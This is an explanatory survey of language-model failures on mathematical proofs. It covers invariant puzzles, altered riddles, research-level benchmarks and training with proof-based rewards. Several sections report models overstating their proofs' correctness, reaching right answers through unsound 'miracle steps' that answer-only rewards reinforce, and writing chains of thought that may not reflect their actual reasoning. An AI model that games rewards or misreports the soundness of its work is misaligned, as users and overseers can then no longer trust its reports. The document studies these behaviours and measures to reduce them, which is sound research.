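Claude Opus 5 solved this problem in July 2026, and most documented examples of a missing preservation step come from earlier or weaker models.

For a 2025 paper by Mahdavi and colleagues, seven evaluators assessed language models' solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the IMO between 2009 and 2023, including 117 in combinatorics. DeepSeek R1 did best, with fully correct solutions to 3.8% of the problems, followed by o3-mini with 3.3% and o1 with 1.9%. Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini had none. The evaluators labelled each faulty solution with one or more of six fallacies, two of which apply when a proof doesn't show that every move preserves the quantity.

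A "proof by example" draws a general conclusion from a few instances, such as declaring the gcd of the board invariant after testing it on 12 and 18. A "proposal without verification" introduces a method without arguing that it works, such as naming g and moving straight to the conclusion. Both omit the required check, but they may need very different repairs. One line of arithmetic can complete the step for g, while the gcd must be replaced with a new invariant.

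Across all areas of mathematics, proposals without verification were the second most common fallacy. Invented facts, such as non-existent theorems, were the most common for four of the five models.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, sorted errors more finely. Their RFMDataset has 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. Ten models wrote one proof for each problem, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and assigned failure modes to the bad ones. Five of the ten failure modes fit the preservation step or the steps around it. The right-hand column below applies them to the blackboard problem:

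| Failure mode | Meaning | What it would look like on the blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| Over-generalization | Concludes that something always holds from a few cases | Sees the gcd of the board survive one move and calls it invariant |
| Vague argument | Relies on intuition or the word "obvious" | Says that the gcd of the exponents clearly stays the same |
| Wrong division | Splits into cases that miss a possibility or overlap | Treats only moves in which m divides n |
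| Hidden assumption | Uses a theorem without establishing its conditions | Says that the moves must stop because the product falls, although some moves leave it unchanged |
| Incomplete proof | Leaves out an essential part | Never shows that an integer greater than 1 survives |

Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct proofs for 59.0% and 59.5% of the problems. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.0% and o3 scored 32.5%. The original R1, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B all scored 15% or below. Eight of the ten models stayed under 60% even at the lowest difficulty level. The models did worse in combinatorics, geometry, number sequences and probability than in algebra and number theory.

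The judge, Gemini, was also one of the two highest-scoring models, so the ranking calls for some caution. Guo and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 240 answers and found close agreement. Where they differed, Gemini tended to be too strict, for example by calling a proof incomplete because it used a correct but unfamiliar theorem. Bias in Gemini's favour therefore probably doesn't explain the other models' low scores.

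The models were also told to reflect on particular failure modes, but this did not solve the problem, which is unsurprising if a model can't identify which of its steps are unsupported.

### As many pigeonholes as pigeons

A named theorem needs a similar check, because it applies only when its conditions hold. Vatter's *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* gives an example from GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of OpenAI's 2025 model. The task, from an introductory course on proofs, is to prove that any n + 1 integers chosen from 1, 2, …, 2n + 1 include two that are relatively prime, meaning that they share no divisor greater than 1.

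The model nearly always started well. It sorted the numbers into the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4}, …, {2n − 1, 2n} and {2n + 1}. Consecutive integers are relatively prime, so two chosen numbers from the same group would finish the proof. The model then appealed to the pigeonhole principle, which guarantees that two chosen numbers share a group only if there are more chosen numbers than groups. But there were n + 1 of each, so the principle did not apply.

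With n = 4, someone could choose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, one number from each of the five groups. The model's proofs usually missed this possibility in one of two ways. Some labeled 2n + 1 a "leftover" and then left it out, counting n + 1 choices among only n pairs. Others included the leftover but relied on the claim that an odd number is relatively prime to any even number, which is false because 9 and 6, for example, are both divisible by 3.

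The statement is true, and the proof needs only a short repair. If no group contains two of the chosen numbers, then every group contains exactly one. The chosen numbers then include 2n + 1 and either 1 or 2, and 2n + 1 is relatively prime to both. Vatter also gives a neater version with the groups {1}, {2, 3}, …, {2n, 2n + 1}. The number of groups again equals the number of chosen numbers. If each group contains exactly one, the chosen numbers include 1, which is relatively prime to every other number.

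GPT-5 Instant never completed the proof of the pigeonhole result in dozens of attempts, but it didn't fail for lack of mathematical knowledge, since it could outline a correct solution to a much more advanced problem about which primes have the form x² + 3y². The slower GPT-5 Thinking usually did prove the result. Judging by the summaries of its chain of thought, it began with the same flawed argument as GPT-5 Instant, found the flaw when it checked, failed to fix it, and started again with another approach. The check therefore seems to have made the difference.

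### Proofs of research problems

An omission is harder to judge in a research proof because only specialists know which steps are routine. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on current research problems whose solutions are unpublished. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems in February 2026 (*First Proof*) and later commented on the best answers they had obtained from GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think.

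One question required a single function W that works for every object of a certain type. Some attempts constructed a different W for each object, which solves a much easier and already familiar problem. This is the same error as choosing a new "invariant" for each move. On a question about graphs, Gemini gave some correct statements but only a vague description of how to finish the proof. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote that it couldn't answer that question and proved a weaker result.

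The second batch, in June 2026, was formally refereed. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten new problems, and 30 experts reviewed the resulting 39 solutions. The editors judged that 17 solutions, covering seven of the ten problems, were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. They judged that three more needed major revisions, and rejected the other 19.

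The editors told referees to count a gap as minor if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. This is close to the standard for leaving out routine moves in an invariant proof. Some answers still fell near the line between minor and major gaps, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's result as "six or seven" problems.

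Referees repeatedly found that the systems worked out routine parts in great detail and passed over the hardest steps. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a problem about matroids, abstract structures that generalise independence, was mostly clear and readable, but its crucial step was one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works. On a problem about random processes, the same model correctly identified the "key point", then tried to justify it by misquoting a theorem that holds almost everywhere, when the proof needed it to hold everywhere. The referees noted that a non-expert would have trouble spotting this error.

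All four systems solved only one of the ten problems. The task was to determine whether a certain space can always be shrunk to a point, and a single counterexample settled it. This fits the difference between possibility and impossibility proofs, but one problem does not establish a pattern.

By October 2026, the best systems were doing considerably better. The third batch again had ten problems, with 30 reviewers and five systems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic harness built mainly around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Their runs cost $1,888 and $36, respectively. But a harness didn't always help. MerLean, which First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists as using GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved four. The open model Kimi K3 had earned full marks on the July olympiad, but the system built on it solved none of the ten problems,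 and all its submissions contained major errors.

The scoring also changed to discourage false claims of success. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could now score below zero, while a blank or openly partial one scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to submit anything for five problems and solved three of the other five. Because the problems and the rules both changed, the improvement since June does not measure progress exactly. Correct proofs could still be hard to follow, and even ProofCouncil received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its answers.

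### Steps that are right one at a time

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) defines four failure modes from the mathematicians' comments on the first batch. A model may fabricate a citation, assert an important claim as if it were background knowledge ("premise smuggling"), or solve a different problem without saying so. It may also get each local step right without checking that the steps are compatible, which the paper calls a local-to-global compatibility gap.

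They then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, for three of the questions. All eight failed, and each relied on at least one important unjustified claim. One proof began with a false statement about a probability measure, described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and the rest followed correctly from it. None of the eight contained a confirmed fabricated citation, so checking the references would not have revealed the main fault.

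Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a detector that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks another model whether the claim has support. All five claims it confirmed were real gaps, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had misapplied a genuine result or carried over a method without comment. GPT-5 Instant made this kind of mistake with the pigeonhole principle, and a phrase search would not reliably catch it.

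The detector does not check for compatibility gaps. The evidence for those comes mainly from one question in the first batch, set by Mohammed Abouzaid. It concerns surfaces in four-dimensional space made of flat faces, with exactly four meeting at every corner. The faces satisfy a geometric condition called Lagrangian, and the question is whether one can always smooth such a surface while preserving that condition. The two best answers correctly proved that one can smooth the surface near any single corner. The next step was to fit the local pieces together.

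One answer wrongly assumed that the regions around the edges could be kept apart from those around the corners, even though every edge ends at a corner. The other answer first altered the surface near the corners, which changed its shape near the edges, so the step designed for the edges no longer applied. Abouzaid writes that lengthy calculations could repair both proofs.

The false blackboard invariant fails in much the same way. The move from 12 and 18 preserves it but creates the pair 6 and 6, and a move from that pair does not preserve it. The correct proof avoids this error because it covers a move from any board, including boards changed by earlier moves.

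## When the invariant allows an outcome but does not prove it possible

A proof with a correct invariant is still invalid if its only reason for calling the target reachable is that the invariant has the same value there as at the start. OpenAI's o1 made this mistake on a puzzle about chameleons, although its invariant and final answer were both correct.

### The chameleon puzzle

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all of them end up the same colour?

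Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. The difference between the two counts that fall stays the same, and the difference between either of them and the third changes by 3. So every difference keeps the same remainder when divided by 3. If all the chameleons had the same colour, the other two counts would both be 0, and their difference would be 0, which is a multiple of 3. But the starting counts differ by 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3, so the chameleons can never all have the same colour.

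In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues changed one digit, so that the island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. The answer becomes yes, and the proof no longer needs an invariant. If each purple chameleon meets a different yellow one, all 47 are maroon after 15 meetings.

### What o1 proved

For the altered version, o1 called the three counts P, Y and M, listed how each kind of meeting changes them, and defined S as the remainder when P + 2Y is divided by 3. It then wrote that "one checks" that S never changes. Leaving this check to the reader was reasonable, because o1 had listed the changes and the arithmetic is easy. P + 2Y falls by 3 when purple meets yellow, rises by 3 when purple meets maroon, and stays the same when yellow meets maroon.

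At the start, P + 2Y is 45, so S is 0. If all 47 chameleons were purple, S would be 2, and if they were all yellow, S would be 1, so they cannot all become purple or all become yellow. If they were all maroon, S would be 0, as at the start. o1's answer gives only this match as the reason they can all become maroon. It leaves out the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off.

The inference fails with three chameleons. Suppose all three are maroon, so the counts are (0, 0, 3), and the target is three purple ones, (3, 0, 0). The target is unreachable because no two chameleons differ in colour, so no meeting can change anything. By o1's reasoning it would be reachable, because in both states S is 0 and every difference between counts is a multiple of 3. A valid argument has to use some fact that distinguishes o1's starting state from this one, such as the supply of purple and yellow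 chameleons that can meet.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheme for classifying errors, which uses the label "insufficient evidence" for a true premise that is too weak to support the conclusion. That describes o1's step well. The value of S is right, but o1 shows only that the outcome is not ruled out, not that it is possible.

Gemini 1.5 Pro made a different mistake on the same version and answered no. It divided the three counts by 3 and correctly found that any first meeting changes the remainders from (0, 0, 2) to (2, 2, 1). From then on it used only the fact that the remainders always add up to 2 modulo 3. This holds for any arrangement of 47 chameleons, so it can't rule any of them out. Gemini ruled out all three single-colour endings anyway, because it gave 47 a remainder of 1 instead of 2. With the correct remainder, the all-maroon ending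 is (0, 0, 2), the same as the start.

### When a matching value is enough

The chameleons can all become one colour exactly when two of the counts differ by a multiple of 3. The invariant proves only that this condition is necessary. A proof that it is sufficient must show how to choose meetings that lead to a single colour from any counts that satisfy it.

Suppose two colours have counts a and b, where b is larger than a by a multiple of 3, and the third colour has count c.

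1. If c is at least 1, a chameleon from the group of b meets one from the group of c. Then b falls by 1 and a rises by 2, so the gap between them shrinks by 3.
2. If c is 0 and a is at least 1, a chameleon from the group of a meets one from the group of b. The gap stays the same, but c becomes 2, so the gap can shrink at the next meeting.
3. If a and c are both 0, all the chameleons already have the same colour.

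Repeating these steps either makes a and b equal or ends with a single colour. Once a and b are equal, chameleons from the two groups can meet in pairs until all of them have the third colour. With 14 purple, 17 yellow and 15 maroon chameleons, for example, one meeting between yellow and maroon gives 16 purple, 16 yellow and 14 maroon. Sixteen meetings between purple and yellow then turn every chameleon maroon.

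So o1's conclusion follows from a true theorem that o1 neither proved nor cited. o1 could have completed the proof with this recipe or, far more simply, with one sentence about the 15 meetings. The three maroon chameleons don't contradict the theorem, because they already have a single colour. They show that a particular target, such as all purple, can be unreachable even when the remainders match.

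The same limitation applies to bounds on the number or cost of moves. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that learns the rules of a game and writes them in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The system proves that a level is winnable by giving a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It also uses a function V that is at most 0 at the goal and falls by no more than the cost of each action, so any winning sequence costs at least the starting value of V. If that value is 5, no sequence costing less than 5 can win, but this doesn't prove that a winning sequence costing 5 exists, or that the level is winnable at all.

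### Ninety-seven familiar puzzles made easy

The altered chameleon puzzle belongs to a set called Unpuzzles. Malek and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each slightly to make its answer obvious. Ten models released between 2024 and spring 2025 answered both versions. Four people marked the answers, one person per answer unless it was ambiguous. They marked only the final answer, so o1's chameleon solution counted as correct.

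They also read the solutions to the simplified versions for assumptions or steps that the model had wrongly or needlessly carried over from the original. Seven of the ten models did as follows:

| Model | Original puzzles correct | Simplified versions correct | Simplified versions with carried-over material |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | Not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 of 97 |
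| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 of 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | Not counted |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 of 97 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 of 97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 of 97 |

Malek and colleagues left o3 and DeepSeek-R1 out of the last count because these models often gave only an answer. All ten models did worse on the easier versions. The gap was smallest for o3, at 13.4 points by these scores, although the figure in the paper's text is 9.1.

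Of o1's 38 solutions with material carried over from the original puzzle, six still had the right answer, as the chameleon solution did. Another 22 were wrong and almost identical to the original puzzle's solution, and ten were wrong in other ways. Thus 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers contained material from the original.

In one of the puzzles, a Gemini model carried a parity argument over to a question that doesn't need it. In the original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers, and the kth person opens or closes every kth locker. Locker n therefore changes once for each divisor of n, and ends up open if n has an odd number of divisors. Only square numbers do, so ten lockers are open at the end. In the simplified version, only the first two people walk past. The first opens every locker and the second closes every other one, which leaves 50 open, but the model still answered 10.

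To test whether the familiar wording was to blame, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the simplified puzzles to new settings. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team. The logic is the same as with 15, 15 and 17 chameleons. All nine models tested on these 64 problems did better in the new settings, including these five:

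| Model | Original | Simplified | Simplified, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

### Recall, selection or a suspected misprint

Malek and colleagues conclude that the models recall the solution to the familiar puzzle even when it no longer fits. The carried-over material is good evidence for this, because o1 had no obvious reason to define P + 2Y modulo 3 for an island where two groups are equal unless it had learned to solve chameleon puzzles that way.

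The scores are weaker evidence because the problems were selected partly by how models answered them. The instructions for simplifying a puzzle were to check that large models still gave the old answer or misused the old solution, and to try another edit if they didn't. Problems selected this way can reveal a weakness, but they can't show how often models fail on simplified puzzles in general.

Malek and colleagues used o1 and a Gemini Flash model to rewrite the puzzles in new settings, and kept a rewritten version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Some of the improvement may therefore also come from discarding versions that the models found hard. o1 improved by nine points, or about six problems out of 64, and still scored well below the 77% it got on the originals. On this subset, o3 did slightly better on the simplified puzzles than on the originals, so its small improvement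 in new settings is weak evidence about recall.

A model might also take an altered version of a famous puzzle for a misprint and answer the question the user probably meant to ask. People do this too, and it can be helpful. *Unpuzzles* did not warn the models that its changes were deliberate. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) has an example that fits this explanation. It changes Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle so that the first pair is "permanently infertile", which means the number of rabbits never grows. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning, dismissed it as trivial, and treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, which brought back the usual Fibonacci numbers. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly.

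In the chameleon problem, o1 used 15, 15 and 17 throughout and reached the right answer for those numbers. A suspected misprint doesn't explain its answer, because the answer for 13, 15 and 17 is no. o1 carried over the method from the 13, 15 and 17 version but not the answer, and that method can't prove that any outcome is possible.

In an altered river-crossing puzzle, four people must cross with supplies in a boat that carries 300 kg instead of the original 100 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, got 290 kg, and noted that this was within the limit. It then immediately contradicted itself, writing that they couldn't all go at once because the boat carries only 300 kg, and gave a plan with five crossings.

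Changing the numbers in an ordinary problem doesn't make any version look like a misprint. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is always M + 1, since Alice is also his sister. With at least 30 tries per version, a 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost always right for one choice of N and M and almost always wrong for another. Models did not have this trouble when asked how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1, so arithmetic and reading were not the obstacle. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their accuracy also varied with the numbers.

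Tests on combinatorics problems suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. For *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024), Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel wrote each of 25 counting problems in five forms. GPT-4 Turbo solved 94% of them in formal mathematical language, 82% in the usual textbook wording, 70% as stories and 67% with larger numbers. The form made no significant difference to the scores of students with olympiad experience. But larger numbers also make the calculations harder, so the lowest score doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo had memorised the textbook versions.

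### Altered riddles and newer models

The Unpuzzles scores only cover models up to spring 2025. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested models from the same period on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions, and found similar results. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

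*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 2026 models, which used 30 riddles from the internet and a version of each with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered every question ten times and got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred people answered six questions each and showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the altered versions right.

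Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.0% of the altered versions right, GPT-5.4 got 43.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.6%, although Claude had the highest score on the original riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to answer it correctly, and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. This is better evidence of interference from memory than the Unpuzzles scores, because it links a model's recall of a particular riddle to its mistakes on the altered version of that riddle.

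But memorization alone doesn't determine the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each reproduce 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, yet their scores on the altered versions differed by more than 50 points. A model can evidently reproduce the original riddle and still detect that the question has changed.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational, since questions that look like riddles usually have one. They reply that the models still don't check whether a given question needs a trick. But the experiment gave the models little opportunity to check, because it ran them all without extended reasoning and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Models that write olympiad proofs can reason at length first, so the riddle scores are weak evidence of how often they would misuse an invariant. ComBench tests this more directly,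 because its programs check the witness as well as the answer.

### Problems with no solution

Making a familiar problem impossible reverses the altered chameleon test. *BrokenMath* (2025) turns competition problems from 2025 into plausible but false statements. GPT-5 accepted the false statement in 29% of cases, the lowest rate among the strongest models tested. Models did so more often on proof tasks and on harder problems. Different prompts and further training reduced the rate, but not to zero.

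BrokenArXiv, the test of false research claims, makes some true statements false by reversing an implication, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. This closely matches o1's error. In the altered chameleon puzzle, for instance, it is true that "if a state is reachable, then S is 0." The converse, "if S is 0, then the state is reachable," needs a separate proof and may be false in other puzzles. A model's overall score combines all kinds of alteration, so it doesn't show how often the model accepts a reversed implication.

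Randomly generated puzzles avoid several problems with altering famous ones. The model has no familiar original to recall, the user can't have misquoted one, and nobody has to choose examples that fool a model. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) generates logic puzzles this way and uses programs to sort them into solvable and unsolvable. For puzzles about combining numbers, it keeps a set of numbers as unsolvable only if an exhaustive search finds no solution. For other types of puzzle, it creates unsolvable cases deliberately, for example by removing connections that every route would need.

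Chameleon puzzles would suit the same method. Forty-seven chameleons can have only 1,176 combinations of colour counts, so a program can follow every possible meeting from any starting state. For each target, it would either find a sequence of meetings that reaches it or prove by exhaustion that none does.

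## Why a model states the principle without the argument

At least four things might lead a model to write "by parity" and stop. Its training may never have penalised the missing step. It may have recalled the conclusion from a familiar solution. It may have lost track of how the moves change the states. Its written steps may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. More than one of these explanations may be true. The first has the strongest support, because proofs improved when researchers changed what they rewarded.

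### Rewards for final answers

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward has usually depended only on the final answer, which a program can check easily. A model that writes only "By parity this is impossible" then gets the same reward as one that writes a complete proof, so training does not encourage it to include the missing steps.

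The models tested on the 2025 USAMO had habits that fit this account. Developers usually tell a model to put its final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and Petrov and colleagues saw many models box answers to problems that didn't need one. Problem 5 asks which values of k make a certain expression a whole number for every n. QwQ correctly worked out that all even values work, then boxed only 2. The models also generalised from small cases, which fits because a pattern in small cases is often enough to guess a final answer. But the judges saw only finished models, so the link to training is an inference.

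In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the link by changing the reward. They first trained a small Qwen model on final answers alone and studied solutions that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. Of the 131 faults they counted, 34 were operations applied without checking their conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be 0. Another 21 were general rules inferred from a few cases, and 21 more were "miracle steps", in which the correct expression appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

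They then used a reward model that scores the whole solution against a rubric for that problem. This led to 71% fewer miracle steps than answer-only training. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers, they gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem. The share of problems with at least one correct, soundly reasoned attempt rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

Larger models from 2025 also reached right answers by unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly but used unsound reasoning on four of those 29. o4-mini answered 25 correctly and used unsound reasoning on 12 of those 25.

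Better steps do not always lead to better answers. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes a method that rewards formally verified steps in logic problems. The method improved the quality of Qwen3-8B's steps even though the model's answers were already nearly all correct.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns to find its own errors

DeepSeek built a whole training method around rewarding proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept invalid proofs as valid. Their method trains three roles in a repeating loop:

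1. A verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a mark. The mark is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians marked the first training proofs, and the verifier earns more the closer its mark is to theirs.
2. A meta-verifier checks the verifier's list of faults. Without it, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark and inventing the reasons. Adding this check raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, by the meta-verifier's own scoring, and its marks stayed as accurate as before.
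3. A generator writes a proof and then assesses it. The verifier marks the proof, and the generator also earns reward for an accurate assessment.
4. The generator's new proofs become training material for the verifier. The verifier examines each one many times, and the meta-verifier confirms or rejects the faults it reports. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking entirely.

The third step addresses the false claims of success. Before the change, a generator that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward is

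R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark the generator gives itself, and m, between 0 and 1, is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment.

Suppose a write-up defines a correct invariant but omits the preservation step, and the verifier scores it 0.5. If the generator rates its proof as perfect, it earns at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. If it reports the omission and rates the proof 0.5, it can earn 0.62. If it fills the gap and recognises that the proof is now complete, it can earn 1. For a worthless proof, the generator earns nothing by rating it as perfect and up to 0.24 by reporting that it fails. Training that rewards only the final answer would give all these write-ups the same reward if they reached the right answer.

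The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs. To find them, the model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then went through up to 16 rounds of revision. In single attempts at 91 easier problems, 24 of them in combinatorics, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area, although its own verifier marked those attempts.

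Another group, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), has since reused the verifier in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. They started from a model that did well on problems with checkable answers but did not always reason rigorously. They trained it on examples of solving, checking and repairing, then used reinforcement learning, first rewarding correct final answers and later rewarding whole proofs as judged by DeepSeekMath-V2. They added the last stage because solutions with correct answers can still contain hidden gaps and incomplete case analysis. The final model scored 57.6% on a set of olympiad proof problems in single attempts, and 70.2% when it could check and revise its work. Because the training had several stages, these scores don't show how much the change of reward contributed.

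Rewards for final answers cannot fully explain why models skip steps. Reasoning models get the most training of this kind, yet Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that they took fewer illogical shortcuts on Putnam problems than ordinary models from the same developers. Long reasoning may give a model more chances to catch a bad step, which could outweigh the effect of the reward.

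A proof-based reward also doesn't guarantee that a model will find the central idea. Missing that idea was the most common reason for failure in ComBench. The IMO problem that DeepSeekMath-V2 failed to solve was Problem 6, the tiling of the 2025 × 2025 grid.

### Recalled conclusions

A well-known puzzle appears many times in a model's training text. Its conclusion is short and always the same, while the argument is longer and varies by author. A model might therefore learn "impossible, by parity" more reliably than the argument for it. Textbooks also leave routine cases to the reader, and a model that imitates them may omit cases that are not routine.

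In the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 applied a familiar method to a problem that no longer needed it. The best evidence that models also recall answers comes from a further experiment by Mang and colleagues. They made their small model answer each problem with no written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among the 64 in 83% of cases where the model's full solution had contained a miracle step, and in 63% of cases where the solution was unsound in some other way. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

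Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor, but the evidence is only correlational. Their example also suggests another cause. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidate answers included 807, 808 and 810, which look more like results of rough calculation than recalled answers.

A model can also take shortcuts on a problem it has not seen. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their test on the December 2024 Putnam, which took place after the stated end of the models' training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still took shortcuts, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of the 17 cases that the automated check had flagged. The model could, however, have recalled the usual answer to that type of problem.

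Recall alone doesn't explain why a model omits the argument, since a model that has read complete solutions could in principle recall the argument as well as the conclusion. Training that rewards only the final answer may be part of the reason, because it reinforces a recalled answer whether or not an argument comes with it.

### Computing a parity and arguing by parity

One might expect a model that can't reliably tell odd counts from even ones to fail at parity proofs. Researchers have studied how networks compute parities, both in theory and by testing models.

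Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the network behind language models. Each input is a string of bits, labelled by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which positions count.

Parity is hard to learn this way because changing any one of the relevant bits flips the label, so a rule that uses all but one of the right positions does no better than chance. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to reduce the average error. There are an enormous number of possible sets of positions, and the adjustment is almost the same whichever set is right. Kim and Suzuki prove that even a tiny error in calculating the adjustment can hide the difference, so learning from the labels alone can take a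 very large number of steps.

Intermediate steps let the network compute parity from two values at a time. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the parities of the four neighbouring pairs are 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means odd. Combining these in pairs gives 1, 1, and combining those gives 0, so the number of 1s is even. Each parity depends on only two earlier values, which the network can identify separately. When training supplies the correct intermediate values, the network can learn the parity in one update.

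In experiments with 64-bit strings, a network trained only on the final label learned nothing, even though it could compute as many intermediate values as it needed. A network trained on the correct intermediate values solved the task. The network therefore needed feedback on its intermediate steps as well as room for them, which is consistent with the case for rewarding whole proofs.

A much larger model can still get a short string wrong. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looks for the length up to which a model makes no errors. GPT-5.2 gave the right parity for every string of up to four bits but answered 1 for 11000, which has two 1s, so its parity is 0. One mistake among the 32 strings of length five is enough to set the limit at four, so the result doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

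In his sample prompt, which is for a multiplication task, Sato asks for only the integer. If he did the same in the parity prompt, GPT-5.2 could not write out the count. He reports that the version with extended reasoning often failed to judge whether a string of parentheses was balanced, but he reports no such failure for parity.

Neither result settles whether a model can write an invariant proof. Kim and Suzuki's theorem is about discovering which bits count, but in Sato's task every bit counts. More importantly, computing a parity gives the value for one state, while a parity argument has to cover every move from every state. For the robot on the grid, the argument is that each move changes m + n by 2, 0 or −2, and the only parities to compute are those of 0 and 1. A program could compute every parity correctly without proving that the moves preserve parity. A model that misjudges the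 parity of 11000 when it answers immediately could still count the 1s in writing, or write a proof that doesn't need such a count.

Poor tracking explains some failures, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the missing arguments. In the stone game, Kimi K2.6 correctly listed how each placement changes its three counts, then got the changes in their differences wrong. A model that just writes "by parity", however, hasn't listed any changes, so there is no calculation to get wrong. The USAMO judges also found the models generally strong at algebra and arithmetic.

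### Written steps and the reasoning behind them

A chain of thought is faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. If it is unfaithful, the argument may be missing because the model reached the answer in some other way.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such cases in Putnam problems. They chose 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess, excluding yes-or-no questions, and kept only the solutions with correct answers. A model identified the steps each answer depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on, then looked for clearly illogical steps that the solution never acknowledged, and people reviewed the cases it found.

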